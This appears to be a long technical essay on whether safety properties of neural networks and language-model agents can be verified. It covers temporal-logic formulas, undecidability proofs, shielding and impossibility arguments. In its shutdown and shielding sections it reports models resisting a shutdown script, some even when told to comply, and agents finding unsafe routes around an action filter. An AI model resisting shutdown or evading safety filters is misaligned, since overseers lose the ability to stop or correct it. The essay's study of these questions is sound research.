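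Language models have far more states. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account, holds 100,000 of them. The window can then be filled in 10^500,000 ways. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine if it always picks the same next token in the same context. But an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would not finish in any practical amount of time on a machine of this size.

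A memory can also be finite at every moment without having a fixed bound. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent as a neural model plus software that maintains memory and calls tools, and notes that stored weights, tokens, memory and code all have finite encodings. The paper uses Turing machines as its common description of such systems. A Turing machine's tape also holds only finitely many symbols at any time, with no fixed bound on how many. If an operator adds storage whenever an agent runs low, a Turing machine describes the agent better than a finite automaton.

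The bound can also change the answer in ways that have little to do with the program's logic. Suppose the earlier job program keeps its counter n in 16 bits. In the unbounded model, EG "not idle" is true at the start, because the program can add jobs forever. With 16 bits, if the program can't add another job when n is 65,535, it must eventually switch, drain and become idle, so EG "not idle" is false. If the counter wraps around to 0 instead, the formula is true again. The unbounded model is therefore more informative about whether the program can put off its work indefinitely, but checking for overflow problems requires the 16-bit model.

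The unbounded model is more informative when the agent never comes near its storage limit, as with text files on a large disk. The bounded model is better when the agent routinely reaches the limit, as with context windows, because what the software drops or summarises when the window is full affects what the agent does next.

Removing a bound can even make checking faster. If a program's call stack can hold at most d entries, the number of states may be exponential in d, but reachability for the same program with an unlimited stack takes polynomial time. If the real program stops when its stack is full, all its runs are also runs of the unlimited version, so one proof of AG p for the unlimited version covers every stack size.

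### How a recurrent network can store a tape

With exact arithmetic, one number can store any number of bits. For example, x can start at 0 and become x/2 + b/2 with each incoming bit b. After the bits 1, 1 and 0, x is 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary and contains the three bits in reverse order. Doubling x moves the latest bit to the left of the binary point, where it can be read and removed, so x works as a stack.

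To act on the latest bit, the network has to compute whether x is at least 1/2. The networks in these proofs mostly use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, solved this problem by leaving gaps between the codes. Write the stack in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. If the latest bit is 0, x is below 1/2, and if it's 1, x is at least 3/4. Since x never lies between these values, a continuous function can tell them apart:

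| Operation | New value | Example with x = 13/16 (latest bit 1, then 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the latest bit | 4x − 2, cut off below 0 and above 1 | 1.25, cut off to 1 |
| Remove the latest bit b | 4x − (2b + 1) | 1/4 |
| Add a bit b | x/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | 61/64 if b is 1 |

Two such numbers can hold a Turing machine's tape, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the rest. The network stays the same size however long the tape gets, but each stored bit needs two more binary digits of precision, so a 16-bit number can hold only eight.

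Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) build on this universality in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. In their model, each agent receives an observation, updates its hidden state and returns an action, and the environment then moves to one of several possible next states. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), whether all runs of the system satisfy the formula. The problem is decidable if the formula concerns only a fixed number of steps.

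The undecidability proof uses only one recurrent agent and an environment that copies the agent's action into its own state. Even the formula "the first component of the action eventually exceeds c" is undecidable, for a given c between 0 and 1. This is an AF property, but the system is deterministic and has only one run from a single starting state, so AF p and EF p are equivalent. The ordinary safety property "the first component never exceeds c" is therefore undecidable too.

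### Agents without memory

Verification remains undecidable for an agent without memory if its environment has memory. Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio published an undecidability proof for memoryless agents in 2022, but Hosseini and colleagues, including Lomuscio, point out a mistake in it. The proof uses ReLUs to build a function that rounds numbers down, which is impossible because that function is discontinuous and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

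Leaving gaps again can restore the result. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies a feedforward network, which has no memory, that controls a physical system called the plant. Here the plant only stores the network's output and returns it as the next input. The network computes one step of a two-counter machine, so running the loop simulates the whole machine.

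The stored numbers are the current line q of the program and the two counters. All three are integers, and it doesn't matter what the network computes for values in between. For example, the expression

a = ReLU(q − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(q − ℓ) + ReLU(q − ℓ − 1)

is 1 if q = ℓ and 0 for every other integer q. If line ℓ adds one to a counter, the network can add a to that counter, which changes nothing on any other line. Tests for zero work in a similar way. If line ℓ jumps to line m when the counter c is 0 and otherwise goes to the next line, the network adds

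a + (m − ℓ − 1) ReLU(a − c)

to q. The last factor is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and c is 0.

Whether the loop ever reaches the machine's last line is a plain reachability question. Schilling and Zimmermann conclude that reachability is undecidable even from a single starting state, for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Reachability from a single state is still semi-decidable, by running the loop. They extend this semi-decidability to infinite sets of starting states when a certain kind of automaton can describe the plant.

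### Undecidability from the choice of inputs

In the proofs so far, the network or the loop does all the computing on its own, but the inputs matter in a proof from Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). Bollig views a recurrent network as an infinite automaton whose states are the possible hidden states and whose moves are the input letters. Whether some input string makes the output equal to 1/2 is then an EF question. It is undecidable, and so are the versions with "at least 1/2" and "more than 1/2".

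The proof uses *probabilistic automata*, finite automata that choose their next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. The network's hidden state stores the probability that the automaton is in each of its states. Each letter has its own matrix of transition probabilities, but a simple recurrent layer has only one matrix. Bollig therefore makes a copy of each state for every letter, which the automaton can enter only by reading that letter, so that all the probabilities fit into one matrix. At each step, the network subtracts 1 from the values of the copies for letters other than the one just read. Since no probability is above 1, ReLU then sets these values to 0.

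To show that probabilistic automata are hard to analyse, Bollig uses a version of Post's correspondence problem in which two tables each translate every letter into a string of bits that starts with 1. No algorithm can decide, for every such pair of tables, whether some non-empty word has the same translation under both.

As an automaton translates a word with one table, it can update its acceptance probability from p to p/2 + b/2 for each bit b of the translation. The final probability is a binary fraction whose digits are the translation in reverse. Let x be this fraction for the first table and y the fraction for the second. Another automaton can follow each table with probability 1/2, swapping acceptance and rejection for the second. It accepts with probability x/2 + (1 − y)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when x = y. Every translation starts with 1, so different translations give different fractions,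 and x = y only when the translations agree.

All the numbers in this hidden state lie between 0 and 1. Bounding their size therefore doesn't restore decidability, whereas bounding their precision does.

### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a whole text at once and represents each token by a vector. Each attention layer computes scores for pairs of positions, then updates the vector at each position using an average of the vectors at all positions, weighted according to the scores. Theoretical work often studies *encoders*, which take a text as input and accept or reject it.

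Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, argue that most verification tasks involve asking whether some input produces a given output. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts a file only if every key is followed by a valid value, one has to determine whether it accepts any file in which some key is not.

This is also an EF question. The states are texts, and a move can add any token to the end. EF "the encoder accepts" is true at the empty text exactly when the encoder accepts some nonempty text, since these encoders don't take the empty text as input. So an undecidability result for this question is a result about ordinary safety properties.

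In one such result, the transformer doesn't even know the order of the tokens. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, show that attention can multiply. Take a text with three a's, two b's and an end marker:

1. If all scores are equal, attention computes a plain average. The first layer can therefore tell every position that b's make up 2/6 of the text.
2. A ReLU step keeps this value at the three a's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. To do so, it computes ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is the value to keep and v is 1 at an a and 0 at any other token.
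3. The second layer averages the results and gets 3 × (2/6) / 6 = 6/36.

The numerator is 3 × 2, the number of a's times the number of b's. With more layers, a transformer can compute polynomials of higher degree in the number of times each token occurs. The negative solution to Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. For any such equation, one can build a transformer that accepts a text exactly when its token counts solve the equation.

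Two attention layers are enough, because extra variables can reduce any polynomial equation to a system of quadratic ones. For instance, x³ = y becomes z = x² and zx = y. A single layer isn't enough for this result. The theorem holds both for softmax, the standard way to turn scores into weights, and for averaging over the positions with the highest score.

Verification can be undecidable even without multiplying token counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* also cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile to softmax transformers and can compare token counts only through linear expressions.

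These constructions need much less precision than the stack in a recurrent network. For a text of a million tokens, the fractions in the two-layer example have denominators of about 10^12, which take about 40 bits to write. A transformer can therefore handle very long texts with numbers of ordinary size, while a recurrent network that stores a million bits in one number needs millions of binary digits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability for encoders with information about positions, even when the number of bits can grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

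If the number of bits is fixed, the question becomes decidable. The same paper shows that it can then be solved in nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME) when the position encoding repeats periodically, as it usually does in practice. For arbitrary position encodings, it is NEXPTIME-hard. Limiting the length of the input also makes the question decidable. For the class of encoders where the question is otherwise undecidable, it is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.

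With *unique hard attention*, each position attends to only one position, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score. Such transformers recognise only regular languages, so the question is decidable, but Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that it's EXPSPACE-complete. In their construction, the text encodes a grid of numbered cells with 2^N columns and any number of rows. From each cell, attention can find the last earlier cell with the same number, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore check a long computation written with one row per step.

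Because of this, a transformer of size polynomial in n may accept some text, but none shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 9, this is 2^512, so no feasible amount of testing would find the text.

| Network | Arithmetic | Does any input produce this output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | exact rational numbers | undecidable |
| Recurrent | fixed number of bits | decidable; finite automaton with 2^(kD) states |
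| Transformer with averaging or softmax | exact, or bits that grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | rational weights | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder | fixed number of bits | decidable; NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary position encodings |

A single EF question is decidable for GCS and BPP, but not for the systems in the undecidable rows. It is still semi-decidable for those systems whenever one can compute their outputs exactly.

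### Memory outside the model

Language-model agents usually keep much of their memory outside the network, in files, databases or the text they have already written. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) describes the standard classes of automata, from finite automata to Turing machines, as finite-state controllers that differ in the memory attached to them. A language model with a finite context window can serve as the controller in an agent.

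*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, can exactly simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to a memory it can read and write. The simulated machine, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and 2 symbols. The simulation required a suitable set of prompts but no change to the model's weights.

The software around the model did part of this work by using regular expressions to interpret the model's output and control the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes this help. The model has no outside memory and keeps writing text, with no limit on length. Its context window moves along the text, so the part the model has written but not yet reread works as a queue.

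The proof translates U₁₅,₂ into a *Lag system*, which repeatedly reads the first few symbols of a string, deletes the first one and adds new symbols at the end. This Lag system has 262 symbols and 2027 rules, and reads two symbols at a time. The simulation therefore depends only on how the model responds in 2027 cases, few enough to check one by one.

Universality is a property of the model together with every program that someone could put into its prompt or memory, so no algorithm can check all of these programs. An agent with a particular prompt and limited tools may use its memory in a much simpler way.

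One also has to decide which of a model's possible outputs count as moves. The finite-state results of Schuurmans and Viriyasuthee assume a deterministic model, but deployed models often sample the next token, and softmax gives every token a positive probability. If every such token counts as a move, EF "the model writes this text" is true for every text. To get a useful answer, one has to exclude tokens below some probability, or ask how likely a bad run is instead of whether one exists.

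### Which class fits which design?

Viriyasuthee proves that certain idealised agents are equivalent to finite-state, pushdown or Turing machines. For agents that run in parallel, the match to formal models below is a modelling argument based on how the agents' memory changes at each step. No theorem establishes this match for actual software.

| Design | What the memory holds | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
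| One model with a finite context window | the text in the window | finite-state system |
| Agent that calls one sub-agent at a time and waits | a stack of unfinished tasks | pushdown system |
| Agent that starts sub-agents and never hears from them again | the number of sub-agents of each type | BPP |
| Agent that starts several sub-agents and waits for their results | a tree of unfinished tasks | PA, PAD or ground tree rewriting |
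| Team whose members hand tasks to one another | the numbers of workers and tasks of each type | Petri net |
| Agent that can rewrite files | the files | Turing machine |

Nested calls to sub-agents work like procedure calls in a program. In Viriyasuthee's model, each task can have only a limited number of subtasks and each result comes from a finite set, so the agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct, a widely used design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, in this class. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, corresponds to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton. Without the limit on subtasks, a task could collect any number of results, and the model would be as powerful as a Turing machine. Limiting how deeply calls can nest makes the system finite-state.

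A BPP can model sub-agents that work independently. For example, a crawler might start a reader for every page it finds, and each reader might submit a report and stop. The rules are "Crawler becomes Crawler and Reader" and "Reader becomes nothing". This model is accurate only if no reader can affect the crawler or another reader, even through a shared file. Each sub-agent must also have one of finitely many types. A finite context window guarantees this in principle, but a usable model needs a few broad types such as "reading" and "reporting".

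A BPP cannot model a parent that waits for its sub-agents. A planner that starts a search and a test, and writes a summary when both have finished, follows the PA rule "Planner becomes Search and Test in parallel, then Summary". If the summary depends on what the sub-agents return, PAD or ground tree rewriting models the system better. For all three classes, as for BPP, the logic EF is decidable and the logic EG is not.

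Members of a team usually have to coordinate while they work. When an idle worker takes an open task, the two are replaced by one busy worker, which is a Petri net transition. Ordinary software can also easily check whether a task list is empty, but a Petri net can't, because it can't test for zero. If a coordinator can add and remove tasks on two unbounded lists and check whether each is empty, it can simulate a two-counter machine. A Petri net is therefore an accurate model only of teams that never act on the absence of something.

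Agents that send messages through unbounded queues can simulate a Turing machine if the queues are reliable, and form a lossy channel system if the queues can lose messages. A GCS suits an agent that stores integers and uses them only in comparisons, such as an auction agent whose every bid must exceed the last by at least 5.

Writable files of unlimited size give an agent the power of a Turing machine. Viriyasuthee shows that an agent with an append-only record has the same power if it can look up any part of its own past. This power comes from an unlimited supply of labels for past events. Retrieval that depends only on a query from the finite context, as in common document-search tools, doesn't add it.

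An agent's class therefore depends heavily on its tools. One writable file can turn a pushdown system into a Turing machine, whereas a read-only file of fixed size can't, because its contents never change. If an agent needs to write files, one can still analyse it as a pushdown system by assuming that every read may return anything from a finite set of results. As with the GCS version of the job program, a proof of AG "not bad" then carries over to the agent, but the analysis can produce false alarms.

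## Which requirements on an agent are EF questions and which are EG questions?

Once an agent and its environment form one transition system, an engineer can write requirements on the agent as formulas about that system. For an agent that looks after a company's records, a state includes the agent's memory, the records, any pending request and whether the agent is on or off. AX p means that p is true in every possible next state, and an arrow means "if ... then".

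| Requirement | Formula | What it takes to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never deletes the records | AG not deleted | one EF question |
| From every reachable state, it can still be shut down | AG EF off | the logic EF |
| It is off one step after a shutdown request | AG (request → AX off) | the logic EF |
| After a shutdown request, it eventually switches off | AG (request → AF off) | both EF and EG |
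| It always eventually hands back control | AG AF control | both EF and EG |
| Some way of continuing keeps it safe forever | EG safe | one EG question |

We can classify a requirement by describing a run that would violate it. A finite run that ends with a deletion violates "it never deletes the records", so the violation is EF (deletion). A run that reaches a request and then stays on forever violates "it eventually switches off after a request", so the violation is EF (request and EG not off). No finite part of that run proves the violation, because the agent might still switch off later.

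Requirements that contain AF are common. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 requirements for systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and delegates them. Fifteen contain AF, including "every user prompt eventually gets a response". Thirteen are AG formulas with at most one-step operators inside, and the other two are plain EF formulas. A single sub-task has finitely many stages, so an algorithm can check all the requirements on its life cycle. The difference between EF and EG matters only when something is unbounded, such as the number of sub-tasks.

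Neither of the two EF formulas matches its description. Both descriptions require that it is *always* possible to reach a certain state. In one, that is a state in which the host agent replies, but the formula is just EF "reply", which is true if one run from the start leads to a reply, even if another leads to a state from which no reply is possible. The correct formula is AG EF "reply". Such mistakes are easy to make, and language models make many more of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

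### What does "it can be shut down" mean?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a 2015 list of requirements by Nate Soares and colleagues, one of which is to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down. The natural formula for this requirement is AG EF off. In Thorstad's own version of the problem, agents must shut down when requested, which is AG (request → AF off) if there is no time limit.

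An agent can meet the 2015 requirement without meeting Thorstad's. The job program from the first section can become idle from every reachable state, but it may also add jobs forever. Similarly, an agent could have a path to "off" at every step and never take it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids AF by making shutdown immediate. If either the human or the agent chooses "off", the system enters a permanent shutdown state at once. This is a one-step requirement inside AG, so it belongs to the logic EF.

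Another weakness of AG EF off is that EF doesn't specify who makes the choices. The formula is true even if the only way to reach "off" is for the agent to switch itself off. A formula expressing that the overseer has control should require that, in every reachable state, the overseer can press the button and every press leads to "off". This again needs only one-step operators inside AG.

If a shutdown takes several steps and the agent can act between them, the question is whether the overseer can force the system into "off" whatever the agent does. Neither "some run" nor "every run" expresses this. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced a logic for such cases, with operators that refer to the runs that can result when one side of a game follows a strategy.

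Thorstad also requires that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. Trying involves an intention, which isn't a condition on the state unless the model includes a way to identify it. A formula can more easily cover the results of such attempts, such as by requiring that the button is never disabled.

### Checking a policy and finding one

A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. Once training has fixed the policy, the remaining choices belong to the environment, or to chance if the policy samples its actions. A safety requirement should hold however these choices turn out, so it has the form AG safe. Hosseini and colleagues define verification the same way, with a system meeting a specification only if all its runs do.

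Before building a policy, an engineer may want to know whether a safe one exists. If the agent makes every choice in the system, this question is EG safe, because a policy can follow the safe infinite run. Finding a way to reach a goal, as in route planning, is an EF question. Checking that a given policy always reaches the goal is an AF question, which is the negation of an EG question.

| | Does this policy always do it? | Is there a policy that does it, if the agent makes every choice? |
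| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay safe forever | AG safe | EG safe |
| Reach the goal | AF goal | EF goal |

Safety is therefore on the EF side when someone checks a finished agent and on the EG side when someone designs one.

Usually the environment makes choices too, so the agent needs a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. This is a *safety game*, and the states from which such a strategy exists form its *winning region*.

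For all three questions, the set of states with a positive answer is the largest set X of safe states that meets a certain condition:

- AG safe: from every state in X, all next states are in X.
- EG safe: from every state in X, at least one next state is in X.
- Safety game: in every state in X, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in X.

Each of these sets is a greatest fixed point. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) proves this for AG and EG, and *Minkowski games* (2016) proves it for a class of games, even when both players have infinitely many moves. For AG, an algorithm can instead search backward from the unsafe states and take the complement of the states it finds. For EG, the complement is the set of states where AF "unsafe" is true, and computing that set is still a question on the EG side.

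A game can be harder than the corresponding EG question. For the GCS that loosely simulates a two-counter machine, the EG question is decidable if the agent makes every choice and only has to avoid the error and halting states, because this simple condition can be added to every step.

Suppose the agent chooses the new counter values and the environment chooses the step out of each checking state. Whenever the agent changes a counter by 2 or more, the environment can move to the error state. The agent can therefore stay safe forever only if it simulates the machine correctly and the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether the agent can stay safe forever. The formula no longer needs the one-step test that detected incorrect simulation in the original proof, because the environment can respond to it directly.

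*How to Win First-Order Safety Games* (2019) contains a similar result for systems described in monadic first-order logic, where each predicate applies to a single object. Two-player safety games described in this logic are undecidable, even though the logic is decidable.

### Shielding

Shielding uses the winning region to make a learning agent safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the region in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. During training and afterwards, a program called the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside the region. It can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it.

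Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. Whenever the agent opens or closes the valve, the valve must keep that setting for at least three seconds.

One can compute the upper limit by hand, using whole litres. The computation starts with all levels from 1 to 99 and discards states from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

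1. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the level may rise by 2. The states with levels 98 and 99 are therefore unsafe.
2. If it must stay open for two more seconds, the same reasoning rules out levels 96 to 99.
3. If the valve is closed and the level is 94, opening it could lead to level 96 with two more seconds to go, which step 2 has ruled out.

The closed state at level 94 stays in the winning region because the agent can leave the valve closed, but the shield must forbid opening the valve at any level above 93. Similarly, the agent may not close an open valve below level 4. The tank is not in immediate danger at either limit, but the shield has to intervene early because the agent would otherwise soon have no safe action left.

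The full game has 602 states, so this computation must end. *GenSys* (2021) describes a tool that performs the same computation on infinite state spaces. After i rounds, its set contains exactly the states from which the controller can keep the system safe for at least i steps. If a round leaves the set unchanged, that set is the winning region, but the rounds may go on forever, as they did for the GCS whose single variable could only decrease.

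The largest set gives the agent the most freedom, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the resulting shield the most permissive one. Safety alone requires only a set of safe states that contains the starting state and in which the agent always has an action that is certain to stay inside the set. *How to Win First-Order Safety Games* shows that if a person supplies such a set for a monadic game, an algorithm can compute the winning strategy from it. The undecidability of the winning region therefore doesn't rule out building a shield for a particular system.

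With a shield, AG safe holds for *every* policy, so nobody has to analyse the trained network. The network may have unbounded memory, because the shield is computed only from the model of the environment. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If more than 2 litres a second can flow into the real tank, the shield may let the tank overflow.

Blocking dangerous actions one by one is weaker than keeping an agent inside a winning region. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a filter stopped 94% of the unsafe actions of agents carrying out transactions with software tools. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. A shield based on a winning region would also block the steps that lead to such routes, but it needs a model of everything the tools can do.

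### Systems with only one possible run

If every state has exactly one next state, only one run starts from each state. "Some run" and "every run" then mean the same thing, so:

EF p = AF p

EG p = AG p = not EF not p

An algorithm for EF questions can therefore answer EG questions too, so if the logic EF is decidable for a class of systems, the logic EG is decidable for all the deterministic systems in that class. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* also shows that the largest sets for AG and EG coincide for deterministic systems. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) uses the same fact for systems whose next state is a function of the current one. Such a system stays safe forever exactly when it starts in the largest safe set that no step leaves.

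The undecidability proofs for GCS and BPP therefore need nondeterministic choice. The systems they construct can simulate a machine incorrectly, and the formula picks out the one run that simulates it correctly.

Determinism doesn't make questions decidable if EF is already undecidable. EF is undecidable for two-counter machines and for the loop of network and plant that Schilling and Zimmermann use to simulate a two-counter machine.

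Few deployed agents have only one possible run. A language model that always picks the most likely token is deterministic, but its input depends on users, websites and other agents. Sampling adds more possible runs. Even if the agent and its environment are deterministic, an engineer may want a guarantee for many starting prompts, which amounts to a choice at the first step.

### Deadlines

Suppose the agent has to switch off within ten steps of a request. A formula can express "off within ten steps" with nested one-step operators: the agent is off now, or every next step leads to a state where it is off within nine steps, and so on. The requirement

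AG (request → off within ten steps)

therefore belongs to the logic EF, even though the agent may run forever and receive a request at any time. A violation is now a finite run, which ends ten steps after a request with the agent still on. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, made the same observation about real-time systems: a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property, while an eventual response does not.

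A requirement with a deadline is often closer to what people want. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of shutdown that lets an agent resist for a while, as long as it shuts down later. Without a deadline, the agent could resist for a thousand years and still meet the definition.

Experiments also need a deadline, because no finite test can show that an agent will never shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for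 GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Some requirements hold without any fixed deadline. When the job program is draining n jobs, it becomes idle after n + 1 steps. AG (drain → AF idle) is therefore true, but no fixed deadline covers every case because n can be arbitrarily large.

One can also limit the whole requirement to a fixed number of steps, which bounds all four operators. Hosseini and colleagues prove that every such question is decidable for their neural agents. Bounded AF is stronger than AF, since an agent that always hands back control within 100 steps also meets the requirement to hand it back eventually. Bounding AG makes safety easier to check but weakens the guarantee, because an agent that deletes nothing in its first 100 steps may still delete something in the next one.

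### Probabilities

For an agent that samples its actions, asking how likely it is to delete the records may be more useful than asking whether it can. If each possible move has a positive probability, EF "deleted" is false exactly when the probability of ever deleting the records is 0, because a deletion takes only finitely many steps and any finite run has a positive probability.

AF and EG don't correspond to probabilities in this way. Suppose an agent keeps retrying a failed upload, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. AF "uploaded" is false because one possible run fails forever, but that run has probability 0, so the upload eventually succeeds with probability 1. An agent that fails an AF requirement may therefore still satisfy the probabilistic version, which can be adequate.

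Small probabilities can add up over a long run. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the records at each step, its chance of doing so within a million steps is about 63%, and over an unlimited run it approaches 100%. A limit on the risk per step is therefore a useful guarantee only with a limit on the number of steps.

Shields can use probabilities too. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents in small grid worlds. In one, the agent may slip into lava, and the shield is based on the minimum probability of ever doing so. Shielded agents entered the lava only a few times during training, while an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents. In another, an adversary hunts the agent, and the shield is based on the adversary's worst possible behaviour, as in a safety game.

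Testing can estimate the probability of failure, but it can't show that it is exactly zero. If 3,000 independent test runs contain no failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that, for a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero.

As stated, the claim is unlikely to be true. Suppose the environment generates n random bits and the agent misbehaves only if they satisfy a given Boolean formula. The probability of misbehaviour is zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so Nayebi's algorithm would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently. If only one of the 2^n assignments satisfies the formula, random tests will almost certainly miss it. The claim becomes plausible if the algorithm only has to distinguish agents that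 never misbehave from agents that do so with at least some minimum probability.

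## Do general impossibility theorems rule out verifying agents?

Several papers argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe or aligned, whatever its design. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent is a program, and any program could be an agent.
2. Safety is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs.
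4. So nobody can verify that an agent is safe.

The first three steps hold up with small repairs, but the fourth does not follow from them.

### Rice's theorem

On each input, a program either halts with an output or runs forever, so it computes a partial function. A property of programs is *semantic* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

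The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Let the property be "never gives a harmful answer", and let B be some program that does give one. For any Turing machine T, one can write a program that runs T and, if T halts, behaves like B. If T never halts, this program never answers, so it has the property. If T halts, the program gives B's harmful answer, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

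*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. The paper assumes a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. This is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for all models.

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take one input and return one output, whereas an agent keeps interacting. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) handles this difference by treating the task and the random bits as the input, and the interaction history as the output.

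The theorem also assumes that the class includes programs that never answer. If every agent in a class is deterministic and always answers, "its first reply to this prompt is yes" is a non-trivial property that anyone can decide by running the agent. But safety over an unlimited time is undecidable even for such agents. For example, an agent could run one step of a program T on each turn, send a reply, and delete the company's records if T ever halts. This agent always answers promptly, and AG "not deleted" is true exactly when T never halts.

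Here even a single EF question is undecidable, so the split between EF and EG plays no part in the argument.

### The containment argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier version of the argument. It uses a function Harm(R, D) that should decide whether a program R harms humans, given the state of the world D as input. The proof constructs a program that runs any program T and then executes a harmful routine. The constructed program does harm exactly when T halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A controller that lets R run exactly when it is harmless is therefore impossible too.

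The proof concerns all programs, though, and a superintelligent machine would be a single program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its possible inputs include every program. The problem is then undecidable even if the machine R is fixed and only its input D varies.

This assumption makes it easy to show that R is unsafe, because for some input R runs a program that halts and then does harm. It is still undecidable which inputs are harmless. A controller could prevent all harm by blocking every run that it can't prove harmless, but it would also block some harmless runs, which the paper's definition of containment does not allow.

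*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. Engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out, so the ability to run any program doesn't determine which programs a system will run. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

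Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the argument that restricted designs can be verified. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. They also argue that it could not be restricted further and still address problems such as epidemics and climate change.

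Neither feature prevents a proof. A program that ignores its input and returns 0 can be written in a Turing-complete language, yet it is easy to verify for every possible state of the world. They would need to show that solving such problems requires a system to run programs that nobody can analyse, but they only assert this.

### From all programs to one agent

In the forum discussion *Design implement and verify*, one contributor objects that the same reasoning would rule out verifying a calculator. To add *a* and *b*, the contributor's example program runs another program, *T*, for *a* steps. It returns *a* + *b* − 1 if *T* has halted by then and *a* + *b* otherwise, so it adds correctly exactly when *T* never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether it adds correctly, but engineers can easily write a program that adds two numbers and prove that it works.

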